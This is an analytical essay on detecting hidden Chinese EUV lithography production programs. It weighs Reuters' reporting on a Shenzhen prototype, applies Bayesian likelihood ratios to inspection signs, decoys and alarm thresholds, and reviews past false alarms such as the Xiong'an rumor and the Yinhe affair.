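In December 2025, Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The table sorts this account by sign and source.

| Sign | What Reuters reported | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Complete machine | Operational since early 2025, with no working chips | Two unnamed people; one on the date it became operational |
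| Projection optics | The Changchun institute got EUV light into the optical system, which still needs much refinement | One unnamed person |
| Identical machines or parts | No second machine; the team salvages parts from older ASML machines | Two unnamed people, on the parts |
| Endurance runs | Tests of unstated length | Two unnamed people |
| Assembly bays and service crews | One prototype that nearly fills a factory floor; no service crews | Two unnamed people, on the prototype |
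| Product masks | Nothing | – |
| Receiving plant | Huawei staff at chip plants, with no mention of preparations for EUV machines | Unnamed people familiar with Huawei |
| Target | Working chips on the prototype by 2028, or more realistically 2030 | Two unnamed people; unnamed people close to the project |
| Purpose | Advanced chips, eventually, on machines made entirely in China | One unnamed person |

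The documents that Reuters reviewed include patents, hiring policies and listings for auctions of older ASML lithography equipment, the latest in October 2025. All of them could exist without a prototype, so the claim that there is one rests on unnamed sources. These sources seem to know the project well. For example, one described a veteran ASML engineer who received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues working under aliases, and another independently confirmed that recruits had false cards.

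Aliases are weak evidence of whether the team wants to build one machine or many. They go well beyond ordinary commercial secrecy and suggest that the state regards the work as sensitive, and the sources say it is classified under national security. But engineers still bound by confidentiality agreements with ASML also have private reasons to hide, since the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer in 2019.

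The salvaged parts are also ambiguous evidence. A team can build one machine from secondhand parts, but auctions are too unpredictable to supply a production series. Reuters also describes about 100 recent graduates who disassemble and reassemble components of EUV and DUV machines while cameras film each desk. That is a sensible way to learn how to copy parts, though it would also help in repairing a single prototype. Reuters doesn't explain how EUV components reached a country where ASML has never sold an EUV machine.

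No public evidence shows that the prototype has full-field optics or synchronized stages, the two basic checks for a scanner project. Reuters' sources say the optics are the main reason it lags behind ASML's machines, and they also don't mention the stages. But they describe an attempt to reverse-engineer a complete ASML machine, so the project is probably more than a light-source experiment.

If the sources are right, this program is building a tool, probably for volume production. The physical evidence supports only the claim that it is building a tool. The aim of volume production is an inference from motive and scale. China can't buy EUV machines and wants to make its own advanced chips, and three of the sources say thousands of engineers are involved, which would be very expensive if the goal were only research. Political signaling, which the Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho suspects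 is behind some Chinese announcements, doesn't easily explain a project that the government tried to hide, unless the government arranged the leak.

The lack of reports of a second machine or a receiving plant is only weak evidence against a production program. One source said that Huawei isolates its teams from each other, so someone in the Shenzhen laboratory might not know what was being built elsewhere.

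### What later statements added

Later statements confirmed little. Within days of the Reuters report, the *Global Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticized it for relying on unnamed sources. According to Asia Times, the *Global Times* did not deny that a high-security EUV laboratory existed in Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen. A newspaper has no duty to deny such a claim, so an analyst shouldn't count the omission as an admission.

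The claim that China is developing EUV equipment has a named source, Huawei executive Richard Yu. He made it on 29 September 2026, adding that China still depended on DUV, and Huawei published a summary on 6 October. Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备* (2026) notes that he gave no details of progress. He also didn't mention a second machine or a plant, so his statement is good evidence that a national effort exists but almost no evidence of what stage it has reached. He said China's advanced chip plants couldn't meet demand, including demand for Huawei's AI chips, which gives the country a motive to want EUV machines in volume.

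Other articles mostly repeat the original Reuters report. For example, TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, cited Reuters when it described the prototype in September, so its report isn't an independent source.

Asia Times also mentions Chinese media reports from March 2025 that Huawei was testing a customized EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen. If that is a different machine, China may have two, which would strengthen the case for a series. But the reports may describe one project, since both accounts say the Changchun institute worked on the optics. Chinese media say Harbin Institute of Technology supplied the light source and put its output at about 100 W, but don't make clear where this was measured. If that were the power at the intermediate focus, a scanner like ASML's of 2016 would expose about 74 wafers an hour. If it were the power at the plasma and a fifth of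 it reached that point, the scanner would expose about 20. Either rate would be enough for small-scale production, but only if the scanner's optics and stages could support it.

### What series production looks like

China's immersion DUV scanner program shows several signs of volume manufacturing that are missing from the Shenzhen account. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* broke the story in July 2026 without naming the manufacturer. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, which carries a Reuters report, identifies it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company. The Information said the company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first deliveries expected in 2026 to leading chipmakers, including SMIC,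 Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

The information about these plans also comes from unnamed sources, but it includes a number for each year and the customers' names, so an inspector could check it by visiting the three chipmakers. One customer trial was apparently under way before series production began. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC had been testing an immersion scanner from the startup Yuliangsheng since September 2025. Aishengna has since absorbed Yuliangsheng's teams.

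Even Aishengna's problems are typical of a manufacturer. *Конкурент ASML* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, reports that delays at local suppliers are limiting this year's output and that some critical parts still come from Japan. A company with five machines on order needs its suppliers to keep up with production, while a team with one prototype can wait for a late part.

Aishengna also shows that secrecy is an unreliable sign, because a company can be almost as secretive as the Shenzhen laboratory while preparing to deliver machines to well-known customers. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Outsiders know about it partly from corporate records, which show that two state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan. Corporate and recruitment records also show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

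*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares Aishengna's five machines, a small series, with ASML's 130 a year. Reuters' source also expects the machines to need further testing. JP Morgan analysts wrote that making a handful was different from making tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, where "reliability over thousands of wafer runs" matters along with yield, overlay and throughput. Aishengna has reportedly started repeated production, but no one outside the company has shown that its machines are reliable.

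An immersion scanner is also easier for a chip plant to adopt than an EUV one. Chinese plants already use ASML's immersion machines and have the masks and resists for them. Before a Chinese EUV scanner could do the same work, chipmakers would need EUV masks, pellicles and resists suited to it, so an analyst would have more preparations to look for.

A scanner can move quickly from trials to series production. About ten months passed between the start of SMIC's tests and the reports of mass production, though some of the teams that joined Aishengna came from SMEE, which had been working on lithography since 2002. ASML's EUV machines reached volume use about eight years after arriving at a chipmaker's plant. An analyst who learned that SMIC had received a Chinese EUV scanner for trials couldn't assume that volume use was still eight years away.

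### The dispute over China's timetable

The optimistic dates and the skeptical forecasts often refer to different events. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. A few months later, The Korea Herald wrote of Chinese "ambitions to begin mass production by 2028", and Ahn, who teaches at Hanyang University, doubted that China could deliver a mass-production system by then. He may well be right, but China could fail to mass-produce in 2028 and still meet the target Reuters described.

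Ahn accepts that China could demonstrate a single EUV system, but he thinks a system for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely before about 2036. He argues mainly that makers need more than a light source. They also need extremely precise mirrors, masks and resists that work with the machine, and long experience controlling particles and hydrogen inside it. He also points out that Nikon and Canon dominated lithography for years but never mastered EUV.

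Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis who used to work at ASML, is less skeptical. He told Reuters that a Chinese light source with enough power, reliability and cleanliness was technically feasible and that only the timeline was in question, because China can copy an existing technology. Nikon's failure is also an imperfect precedent, since a state that can't buy EUV machines might continue a program that a company would abandon.

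Fouquet's view has hardly changed. In April 2025 he said China would need "many, many years", and in October 2026 he called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low". He knows the technology well, but he was speaking to investors, and competing with ASML would take much more than building a few working scanners. He also said that restricting ASML's sales would give Chinese companies more motivation to build their own tools.

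The skeptics can cite a poor record of earlier Chinese claims. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that rumors of a domestic 5 nm capability proved false and that China made its 7 nm chips on stockpiled ASML machines. But the DUV news has weakened one of the skeptics' examples. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn recalls that China claimed a scanner with an argon fluoride laser, the type used in immersion machines, and says he has yet to hear of its use in mass production. By then Aishengna had reportedly been building such machines for about three months. If they pass their trials in Chinese plants, the example will no longer support his case.

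ASML's history suggests that first chips in 2030 would be consistent with the forecast by Low and colleagues of commercial-scale machines in the late 2030s. ASML took 11 years to get from its first working chip with an EUV layer to volume use. If the Shenzhen team produced its first chips in 2030 and took as long, volume production would begin in 2041. If it took half as long, volume production would begin around 2035 or 2036, slightly earlier than the forecast.

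All these dates are for machines that a chipmaker could use profitably in large numbers. A government indifferent to cost could start sooner, so an inspectorate should expect a small production program to appear some years before the skeptics' dates.

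## Weighing the indicators together

Most of what an analyst learns about a site fits both research and production, so a judgment usually has to rest on several signs at once. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is at a production program than at a research site. An observation with a ratio of 1 is equally probable at both, so it doesn't help tell them apart, even if it sounds suspicious.

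Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example from the CIA's work on the Middle East in the 1970s. An analyst who puts the chance of an Israeli attack on Syria at 10% hears Israel's finance minister describe the country's economy as a war economy. The analyst considers the remark 99% likely if Israel is planning an attack and 80% likely if it isn't. The ratio of these two likelihoods is only 1.24, so the estimated chance of an attack rises only to 12%.

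In earlier CIA-sponsored research, analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence, and a computer did the multiplying. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* reports that some psychologists had found that people judge single items better than they draw conclusions from many.

### A screen of 200 sites

Suppose there are 200 research sites and a 10% chance that one hidden production program also exists. Both numbers are illustrative. The earlier estimate was about 32 sites, and using 200 leaves room for companies and unknown laboratories. An inspectorate screens all the sites from outside, using purchase records, satellite pictures and job advertisements. The screen flags 90% of production programs and wrongly flags 5% of research sites.

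On average it flags ten research sites. It also flags 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 production programs, so the share of flagged sites that are real is

$$\frac{0.09}{10 + 0.09} \approx 0.9\%$$

Any one site starts at odds of 0.1 to 200, or 1 to 2,000. The screen's likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which raises the odds to 1 to 111.

The number of flagged sites doesn't show whether a program exists either. The count averages 10.9 with a program and 10 without one, and it varies by about 3 from chance alone.

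A 90% detection rate is generous for a hidden site. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) target for detecting diversions of significant amounts of nuclear material at about 90%. Inspectors usually know where such material is supposed to be, which isn't true of a hidden site. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that an older IAEA system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

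An analyst who starts at odds of 1 to 2,000 needs a combined likelihood ratio of 2,000 to reach even odds. Three independent signs with ratios of about 12.6 each would be enough, because 12.6³ ≈ 2,000. To be 90% sure, the analyst needs a combined ratio of 18,000, or about 26 for each of the three signs.

These requirements depend heavily on the starting odds. With 32 sites and a 50% chance of a program, a combined ratio of 64 would give a site even odds. Huawei's statement that China is developing EUV equipment might justify putting the chance of a program there well above 10%. But Reuters located the prototype in Shenzhen, so its report only slightly raises the odds for a university laboratory in another city.

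Analysts can also set the starting probability too high. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter from a CIA book on the psychology of analysis, warns that constructing a detailed scenario makes the event seem more probable. Someone who has spent months working out how to hide a scanner is therefore probably not the best person to choose the starting probability alone.

A probability of zero is also a bad choice because, as Schweitzer points out, no later evidence can raise it. An analyst who was certain that national laboratories don't build scanners could never have identified the Engineering Test Stand.

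### How much each sign is worth

Schweitzer describes a case in which analysts could check their ratios. They identified military units in photographs from features such as a group of ten tanks, which they might expect at 90% of motorized rifle battalions but only 10% of infantry units. They began with expert guesses and later added a study of known units.

No dataset of clandestine scanners exists, so the ratios in the table below are judgments. An inspectorate could measure how often research sites show each sign, but there may be too few sites to establish a large ratio. If none of 20 research sites shows a sign, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so the ratio could be as low as about 7 even if every production program shows the sign. Establishing a ratio of 100 by counting would take about 300 research sites, none of them showing the sign. The large ratios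 are therefore based on reasons why a research site wouldn't need what was observed.

The third column compares a production program with a one-off scanner program, which builds a tool but has no plans for volume production. Strength refers to the comparison between production and research.

| Sign | Ratio against research | Ratio against a one-off scanner | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
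| Announcement of a new EUV source | 1.5 | 1 | Weak | Inspection companies make them too, and publicity attracts funding |
| Secrecy or a halt in publications | 2 | 1 | Weak | Trade secrets, export controls and chance also explain it |
| Orders for tin, a laser and vacuum equipment | 3 | 1 | Weak | Any tin-plasma laboratory needs them |
| 300 mm wafer handling in vacuum | 3 | 1 | Weak | Some resist stations and all modern chip plants have it |
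| Optics, stage and source specialists moving to one address | 8 | 1 | Medium | Research seldom needs all three, but large institutes employ them |
| More than 50 W at the intermediate focus | 10 | 1.5 | Medium | Inspection and resist tests need far less |
| Vacuum stages that move mask and wafer in step | 15 | 1 | Medium | Few research tools scan, though electron lithography has used such stages |
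| Full-field EUV optics and scanning stages for the same machine | 100 | 1 | Strong | Research tools work on small fields |
| Third identical set of scanner hardware | 100 | 20 | Strong | Researchers usually change the design between sets |
| Chip plant preparing for EUV scanners that ASML isn't supplying | 100 | 30 | Strong | Only volume use justifies the expense |

A claim to have developed an EUV source and printed a pattern is a weak sign of a production program. According to The Tribune, the Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho said that Esol, a Korean company that develops sources for inspection, could truthfully make that claim, but he thought it would mean little for commercial chip production.

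The comparison with one-off scanners matters because a sign can rule out research without establishing the program's purpose. Zlotnick describes the same problem with a larger country moving troops toward a border. If earlier threats have convinced the analyst that the country wants either to invade or to intimidate, troop movements are almost equally likely under either aim, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

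Suppose the analyst expects 0.2 one-off scanners in addition to the 0.1 production programs and 200 research sites, and the screen flags one-off scanners and production programs equally well. The next table covers a flagged site where inspectors then find two of the strong signs. It treats the flag and the two signs as independent evidence.

| Evidence so far | Production program | One-off scanner | Research site |
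|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.1% | 99.85% |
| Flagged by the screen | 0.9% | 1.8% | 97% |
| Full-field optics and scanning stages | 24% | 49% | 27% |
| Third identical set of hardware | 90% | 9% | 1% |

After finding the optics and stages, an analyst who considered only research and production would have put the chance of production at 47%, about twice the correct figure.

The ratios in the first table assume that the analyst has established the fact. A report of the fact is worth less. Say that 80% of production programs and 0.8% of research sites have full-field optics and scanning stages, which gives the ratio of 100. An informant reports them half the time when they exist, but also makes the same claim about 2% of sites that don't have them. The likelihood ratio of the report is then

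$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.02}{0.008 \times 0.5 + 0.992 \times 0.02} \approx 17$$

A strong sign from this informant is only medium evidence. Zlotnick adds that analysts tend to believe reports that agree with what they already think, so they in effect count the earlier evidence twice.

Not finding a sign is also evidence, but how much it counts depends on how often production programs show that sign. With the same figures, a thorough inspection that finds no such optics and stages has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.992, or about 0.2, which cuts the odds of a production program to a fifth of what they were. If only 30% of production programs have reached a third set of hardware, not finding one cuts the odds by less than a third. A satellite image that couldn't have shown either sign leaves the odds unchanged.

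Small errors in the ratios also compound. If three ratios of 12.6 are each too high by a factor of two, the real combined ratio is 250 and the chance of a program is 11%. If each is too low by the same factor, the chance is 89%. Schweitzer's office had several analysts rate the evidence separately and published the range of their answers, which at least showed readers how much the analysts disagreed.

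### Signs with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent within each class of site. Orders for tin, a laser and vacuum equipment are not, because a physicist who decides to build a plasma source needs all three. The correct formula for two signs $A$ and $B$ is

$$L = \frac{P(A \mid \text{production})}{P(A \mid \text{research})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, \text{production})}{P(B \mid A, \text{research})}$$

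A laboratory that has ordered a droplet generator will almost certainly order a laser too, whatever its purpose. The second fraction is therefore close to 1, and the two orders together are only slightly stronger evidence than the first alone.

Treating related indicators as independent can make an ordinary laboratory look like a scanner factory. A laboratory might have purchase records for tin, a droplet generator, a laser, a vacuum chamber, pumps, hydrogen equipment and an EUV mirror, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the seven ratios gives 2,187, which would raise prior odds of 1 to 2,000 to better than even. Because the purchases are so closely related, the correct combined ratio is still about 3, and the odds are 1 to 667.

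Less obvious overlaps between signs also greatly weaken the combined evidence. Suppose each of the three signs with a ratio of 12.6 appears at 63% of production programs and 5% of research sites. Some research sites are large industrial collaborations that tend to show several signs. If 30% of the research sites with one sign also have another, and half of those with two have all three, the ratios become 12.6, 2.1 and 1.26. Their product is 33 instead of 2,000, and the odds are 1 to 60.

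Export controls can also produce several indicators at once. A research institute under sanctions may hide its purchases, stockpile spare parts and publish less. Similarly, news reports that retell the Reuters investigation of the Shenzhen prototype all rely on the same source.

Schweitzer's office asked analysts to rate only one item from any overlapping group. A more exact method is to draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and assign probabilities along the arrows. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) applies one to an arms control inspection, based on a design by a research group at AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. In a network for EUV sites, arrows would run from one box labeled "builds a plasma source" to all seven purchases, so an analyst couldn't accidentally count them seven times.

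Looking for a different kind of evidence is better still. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detecting hidden data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work for many claims, including those about chip production. An employee's account of seeing the scanning stages would add much more to a file of purchase records than another purchase record would.

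### Programs split among several sites

A state could divide its program so that each part looks like research. The Shenzhen project already seems to be spread across several organizations. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, describes Huawei as coordinating state research institutes and private companies.

Suppose a state splits work on the light source, mirrors, stages, masks and control software among five of the 200 laboratories. Before any evidence is considered, the odds that a given laboratory takes part are about 1 to 400. If each of the five shows only weak signs, with a combined likelihood ratio of 3, its odds rise to about 1 to 133, which is still lower than for an average site flagged by the screen. Inspectors could visit all five and miss the program, because they would correctly report that none of the laboratories was building a scanner.

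The analyst therefore has to judge groups of sites. Two hundred laboratories can form 2.5 billion groups of five, so any one group starts at odds of about 1 to 25 billion. If 30% of research sites show the weak signs, 5.5 million innocent groups consist entirely of such sites. Smaller pieces also have more innocent lookalikes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts.

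Links between sites can narrow the search. For example, the DUV scanner companies Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) also reports that Yuliangsheng is an affiliate of SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker.

A shared funder is weaker evidence. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huawei is funding China's lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC. Because so much of the industry is connected to Huawei, a supplier's connection to it doesn't show whether that supplier works on EUV. In the example, 200 sites form 19,900 pairs, so if 1% of innocent pairs share a funder, the analyst will find about 200 innocent pairs that do.

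The best evidence linking laboratories to one program comes from parts that have to fit together. If one laboratory's mirrors light a strip of exactly the size that another laboratory's stages are built to scan, both are probably working on the same machine. Drawings of a common frame or shipments to the same building would be similar evidence. Research groups also build instruments together, but not usually full-field scanners. The program has to assemble its machine somewhere, and the strong signs should appear there.

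Suppose the links leave 50 groups worth examining, with an 80% chance that the program is among them if it exists. A test that catches 90% of real networks and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones would give 2.5 false alarms on average, compared with ten for single sites. But each false alarm now involves five laboratories, so an average of 12 or 13 laboratories would be wrongly suspected. The chance of at least one false alarm is 92%, and fewer than 3% of the flagged networks would be real. The inspectorate should decide how to define a group before it looks at the results, because an analyst who keeps regrouping the sites will eventually find a suspicious combination.

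Splitting a program also creates risks for the state, because more people know about it and more parts have to travel. If each of five sites has an independent 20% chance of exposing the program, the chance that at least one does is 67%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that spreading a violation over several routes can make detection more or less likely, depending partly on how correlated the chances are. For example, five sites protected by one competent security service might all stay hidden.

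### Decoys and evasion

A state could leave its production program visible and build harmless laboratories that also set off the screen. These decoys would break no rule if EUV research is legal. Adding 40 of them to the 200 research sites would raise the average number of false alarms from 10 to 50 and cut the screen's likelihood ratio from 18 to 4.3. Inspectors who could visit 12 sites a year would normally be able to visit every flagged site. With the decoys, if they chose among the flagged sites at random, they would have only a 24% chance of reaching a flagged production site in a given year.

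Inspectors can counter this by prioritizing signs that are expensive to fake. A decoy with a laser and some tin is fairly cheap, but adding full-field optics and scanning stages would mean building most of a scanner. A short visit to check the size of the optical field could therefore rule out many decoys.

A program can also avoid the signs that inspectors look for. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* lets inspectors assume that a host would present a fake nuclear source only if it was extremely likely to pass their tests. A scanner program would presumably choose its cover just as carefully. If production programs bought lasers through intermediaries and only 30% left a purchase record, the same share as research sites, the likelihood ratio for that record would be 1 instead of 3. The strong signs are harder to avoid because a production program needs its optics and stages, even if it can hide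 them.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

The right threshold depends on what the inspectorate does when a site crosses it. If acting on a false alarm costs $C_F$ and failing to act on a real program costs $C_M$, acting is worthwhile when

$$\text{odds} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The odds of a program after the screen are 1 to 111, so a visit is worthwhile if missing a program would be more than 111 times as bad as making a needless visit. That seems likely for a program that could break the whole agreement. A public accusation at the same odds would almost certainly be wrong, and false accusations are harmful, so an accusation needs a higher threshold than a visit. IAEA inspectors already work in two steps, according to Baker, first identifying a suspect site from intelligence tips and their own analysis and then investigating it.

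An inspectorate could try to manage with one step by making the screen stricter. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which proposes checking for banned weapons with a particle beam, adds up many small pieces of evidence into a score. The scores of innocent and guilty objects then follow two bell curves of equal width. If the same were true of EUV sites, a stricter threshold would have these effects:

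| Research sites wrongly flagged | False alarms among 200 sites | Programs caught | Share of flagged sites that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 2 | 73% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 43% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 21% | 52% |

To make half the flagged sites real by this method, the inspectorate would have to miss almost four programs in five. More evidence is a better solution. In the same model, the amount of evidence needed is

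$$\Lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}(z_F + z_D)^2$$

where $z_F$ and $z_D$ are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the chosen false-alarm and detection rates. For the original screen, $\Lambda$ is 4.3. To catch 90% of programs with even odds at each flagged site, it has to be 10.6. So two and a half times as much independent evidence would reduce the false alarms from 10 to 0.09 without missing any more programs.

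The paper also proposes taking the most informative measurements first and stopping once they suffice, which keeps the radiation dose low. Inspectors could limit their intrusion in the same way by asking about optics and stages first.

The threshold also depends on how much time is available. ASML's alpha tools existed 13 years before EUV reached volume use, so an analyst who waited another year at that stage would lose little warning time. If each year's results were independent, an annual review that caught 30% of programs each year would catch 94% within eight years. Over the same period, it would wrongly flag about 8 of the 200 research sites if its false-positive rate were 0.5% a year, and 67 if the rate were 5%.

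The years aren't independent, because a program that is well hidden this year will probably be well hidden next year. Evidence also loses value as it ages. Zlotnick calls this a general problem in intelligence, and Schweitzer's office dealt with it by dropping older items and recalculating. A laboratory that had no scanning stages three years ago could have them now, so a clean inspection should count for less with each year that passes.

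China's immersion DUV scanners went from trials to series production in ten months, which suggests that waiting becomes riskier as a program approaches production. An analyst who finds a new EUV scanner in trials at a chip plant should therefore need less certainty to raise the alarm than one who finds a prototype in a laboratory.

The inspectorate should choose its thresholds before it examines a particular site. *SNIF* (2010), a proposal to find undeclared reactors by detecting neutrinos, first sets the tolerable rate of false alarms and then derives the threshold from it. If governments would accept one false finding every 20 years and inspectors reviewed 200 sites a year, the false-alarm rate for formal findings would have to stay below 0.025% per site per year.

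An inspectorate might, for example, visit a site when the odds reach 1 to 150 and make a formal finding when they reach 20 to 1. It would then visit every site flagged by the original screen. The site with three identical sets of scanner hardware, at odds of 9 to 1, would fall short of a formal finding, and inspectors would next look for the chip plant that was going to use the hardware.

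## What false alarms have cost and would cost

No inspectorate has ever accused a laboratory of hiding an EUV scanner, so any estimate of the harm from a false accusation has to rely on other cases. Social media users and journalists have already spread several false alarms about Chinese lithography, which show how such mistakes begin. The US government also raised three arms control alarms in the 1990s that later checks didn't confirm, and these show what follows when a government acts on a mistake.

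### The plant in Xiong'an

In September 2023 a picture circulated on the Chinese internet that supposedly showed an EUV plant under construction in Xiong'an. Fan (2023) reports in *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine* that the institute, whose teams had worked on the building, identified it on 18 September as the High Energy Photon Source, a synchrotron that will make X-rays for studying molecules and atoms. Construction had begun in 2019 in Huairou, a district on the other side of Beijing from Xiong'an.

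The rumor grew out of real research. Tsinghua University's work on steady-state microbunching, the accelerator method for making strong EUV light, dates to a 2010 proposal, and the team published its first experimental test in *Nature* in February 2021. In January 2022, according to Zhang, a team member told a workshop that the group had designed a source of more than 1 kW. In February 2023 he presented the project at a meeting in Xiong'an, and the team visited the area to choose a site.

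Few people outside the field noticed the Tsinghua light source until 29 August 2023, when Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Wang (2023), in *The Internet reports that Tsinghua has broken through the lithography technology chokehold*, traces the excitement to a video posted around 13 September. According to its title, the Tsinghua light source had been born, with 40 times the power of EUV lithography machines. Nobody had built the source, and its design power was only four times the 250 W that Zhang gives for ASML's source. The picture from Huairou then seemed to show the factory.

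An analyst could have rejected the picture without waiting for the institute, because the synchrotron in Huairou is about 1.4 km around, roughly ten times the size of the ring that Tsinghua was planning.

The denials could mislead too. Wang called the Xiong'an factory a rumor and a lie, and he argued that such a civilian project would need a public approval, which he couldn't find. He was right that no factory existed. But Zhang reported that the Tsinghua team was actively discussing a site with the Xiong'an authorities, so someone who had read only the denials would have dismissed a real plan.

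News reports then exaggerated the plan. A week after the institute's denial, Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology... Promoting Localization Amid US Sanctions* described the factory "to be built" in Xiong'an, and DW (2023) told its Chinese readers that scientists had announced a giant chip factory. The project's leader, Tang Chuanxiang, had asked only for a research light source that scientists and companies could try out. He also said that China was still a long way from having its own EUV machines.

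The only documented harm was to the researchers. According to Zhang, the attention disrupted their work so much that they stopped giving interviews. A false alarm can therefore create another misleading sign, because an analyst who noticed their silence a year later might have mistaken it for secrecy.

### The scanner due in 2025

On 7 and 8 March 2025, two users posted the same photograph on X. According to All About Industries, it reportedly showed an interferometer, a device for precise measurement, from a Huawei EUV system. One of the users claimed that Huawei was testing a Chinese EUV machine in Dongguan that made its light with a laser-triggered discharge. The user said trial production would start in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026.

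The trade press reported this within days. TrendForce's *China’s Homegrown EUV Machines Rumored for Q3 Trial Production* (2025) cited the website TechPowerUp, and both traced the story to accounts on X. Clarke pointed out in *China-developed EUV lithography could trial in 2025* that the posts named no sources. An analyst who counted the articles would have found what looked like plenty of confirmation, but all of it depended on one photograph.

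Heise examined the photograph in *Lithography systems*. According to Google's translator, the lettering on the machine described an interferometer for aligning EUV lithography lenses. Heise concluded that the box was an accessory for handling wafers and had nothing to do with a machine that exposes chips. The box certainly wasn't a scanner, but a team that needs to align lithography optics is probably building some, so if the label was genuine, it was stronger evidence of a tool-building program than Heise acknowledged.

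The third quarter of 2025 passed with no public sign of trial production. In December, Reuters' sources described the Shenzhen prototype, which the team had completed early that year, about when the photograph appeared. It had made no working chips, and in October 2026 The Tribune still described it as having made none. Whether this was the machine in the rumor or not, the claimed timetable was at least two years too early, because the government's target for working chips was 2028.

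van Gerven (2025), in *The irresistible whispers about China’s semiconductor progress*, had judged the timetable highly unlikely and noted that such rumors kept spreading "even after many false alarms". He was right about the timetable. But a reader who concluded that China had no EUV machine at all would have been wrong, if Reuters' sources are to be believed.

Other alarms have come from misread numbers. According to Heise, people thought in autumn 2024 that China had built DUV machines for making 8 nm chips. The government documents behind this claim described machines for the much older 65 nm generation, with an overlay of 8 nm.

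### An accusation without published evidence

According to The Next Web's *The US says one of ASML’s top chip tools is in China*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders in June 2026 that one of the company's most advanced machines, or parts of one, might have reached China. His team said it had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and transport equipment there, but declined to show that evidence. ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine, or any part designed specially for one, to China.

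Nobody outside the US government can say whether this is a false alarm. Reuters' account of salvaged parts in Shenzhen is some evidence that EUV components have reached China, but not that ASML sent them.

SoylentNews' *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China* describes a presentation ASML gave in its defense, in which it counted 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 in retirement, none of them in China. ASML also says its scanners send it data continuously, so it would notice an interruption. Inspectors could check the count, but they would have to see all 340 machines, because checking a random half would reveal a single missing machine only half the time. Even a complete count wouldn't settle the question about parts.

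ASML's spokesperson said that earlier unfounded rumors about its compliance had been "damaging to our reputation". The company didn't put a figure on the damage.

### True results, announced loudly

True statements can cause a false alarm. Ahn Jin-ho gave Jo the example of Esol, the Korean maker of inspection sources. He said that if Koreans announced Esol's work the way Langdao Silex announced its own, they could truthfully claim a new EUV source and a printed pattern. Many readers would take that to mean a scanner.

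Langdao itself exhibited its source without switching it on, as Tom's Hardware notes, so everything known about its performance comes from the company.

Ahn thinks one purpose of such announcements is to persuade the United States that its export controls are failing and should be lifted. Other announcements are aimed at a domestic audience. According to CSIS, Chinese local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention, and good news helps them win recognition and money. Its example is an electron-beam machine that Hangzhou's government announced in 2025, with a claimed line width of 8 nm. Chinese media presented it as a way around ASML. The machine may well be useful for research and for making masks, but it is far too slow for volume production because it draws each pattern point by point.

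A startup has similar reasons to exaggerate, since investors will pay more for a future rival to ASML than for a maker of laboratory lamps.

An agreement that capped chip production would change these incentives. A company that claimed to be three years from mass production would attract inspectors, so it would probably start describing its EUV source as an inspection tool instead. Analysts would then see fewer exaggerated claims and more modest ones, which they couldn't take at face value either. Some governments might still exaggerate, for example to get better terms in a negotiation.

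### The Yinhe

In late July 1993 the US government told China that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which Iran could have used to make chemical weapons. American officials said they had reliable intelligence. China investigated and denied the charge.

US warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which waited in international waters for about three weeks. The two governments then agreed on an inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi officials searched the cargo with American experts present. They searched the containers bound for Iran first, then the others. On 4 September, Chinese, Saudi and American representatives signed a report concluding that neither chemical was on board.

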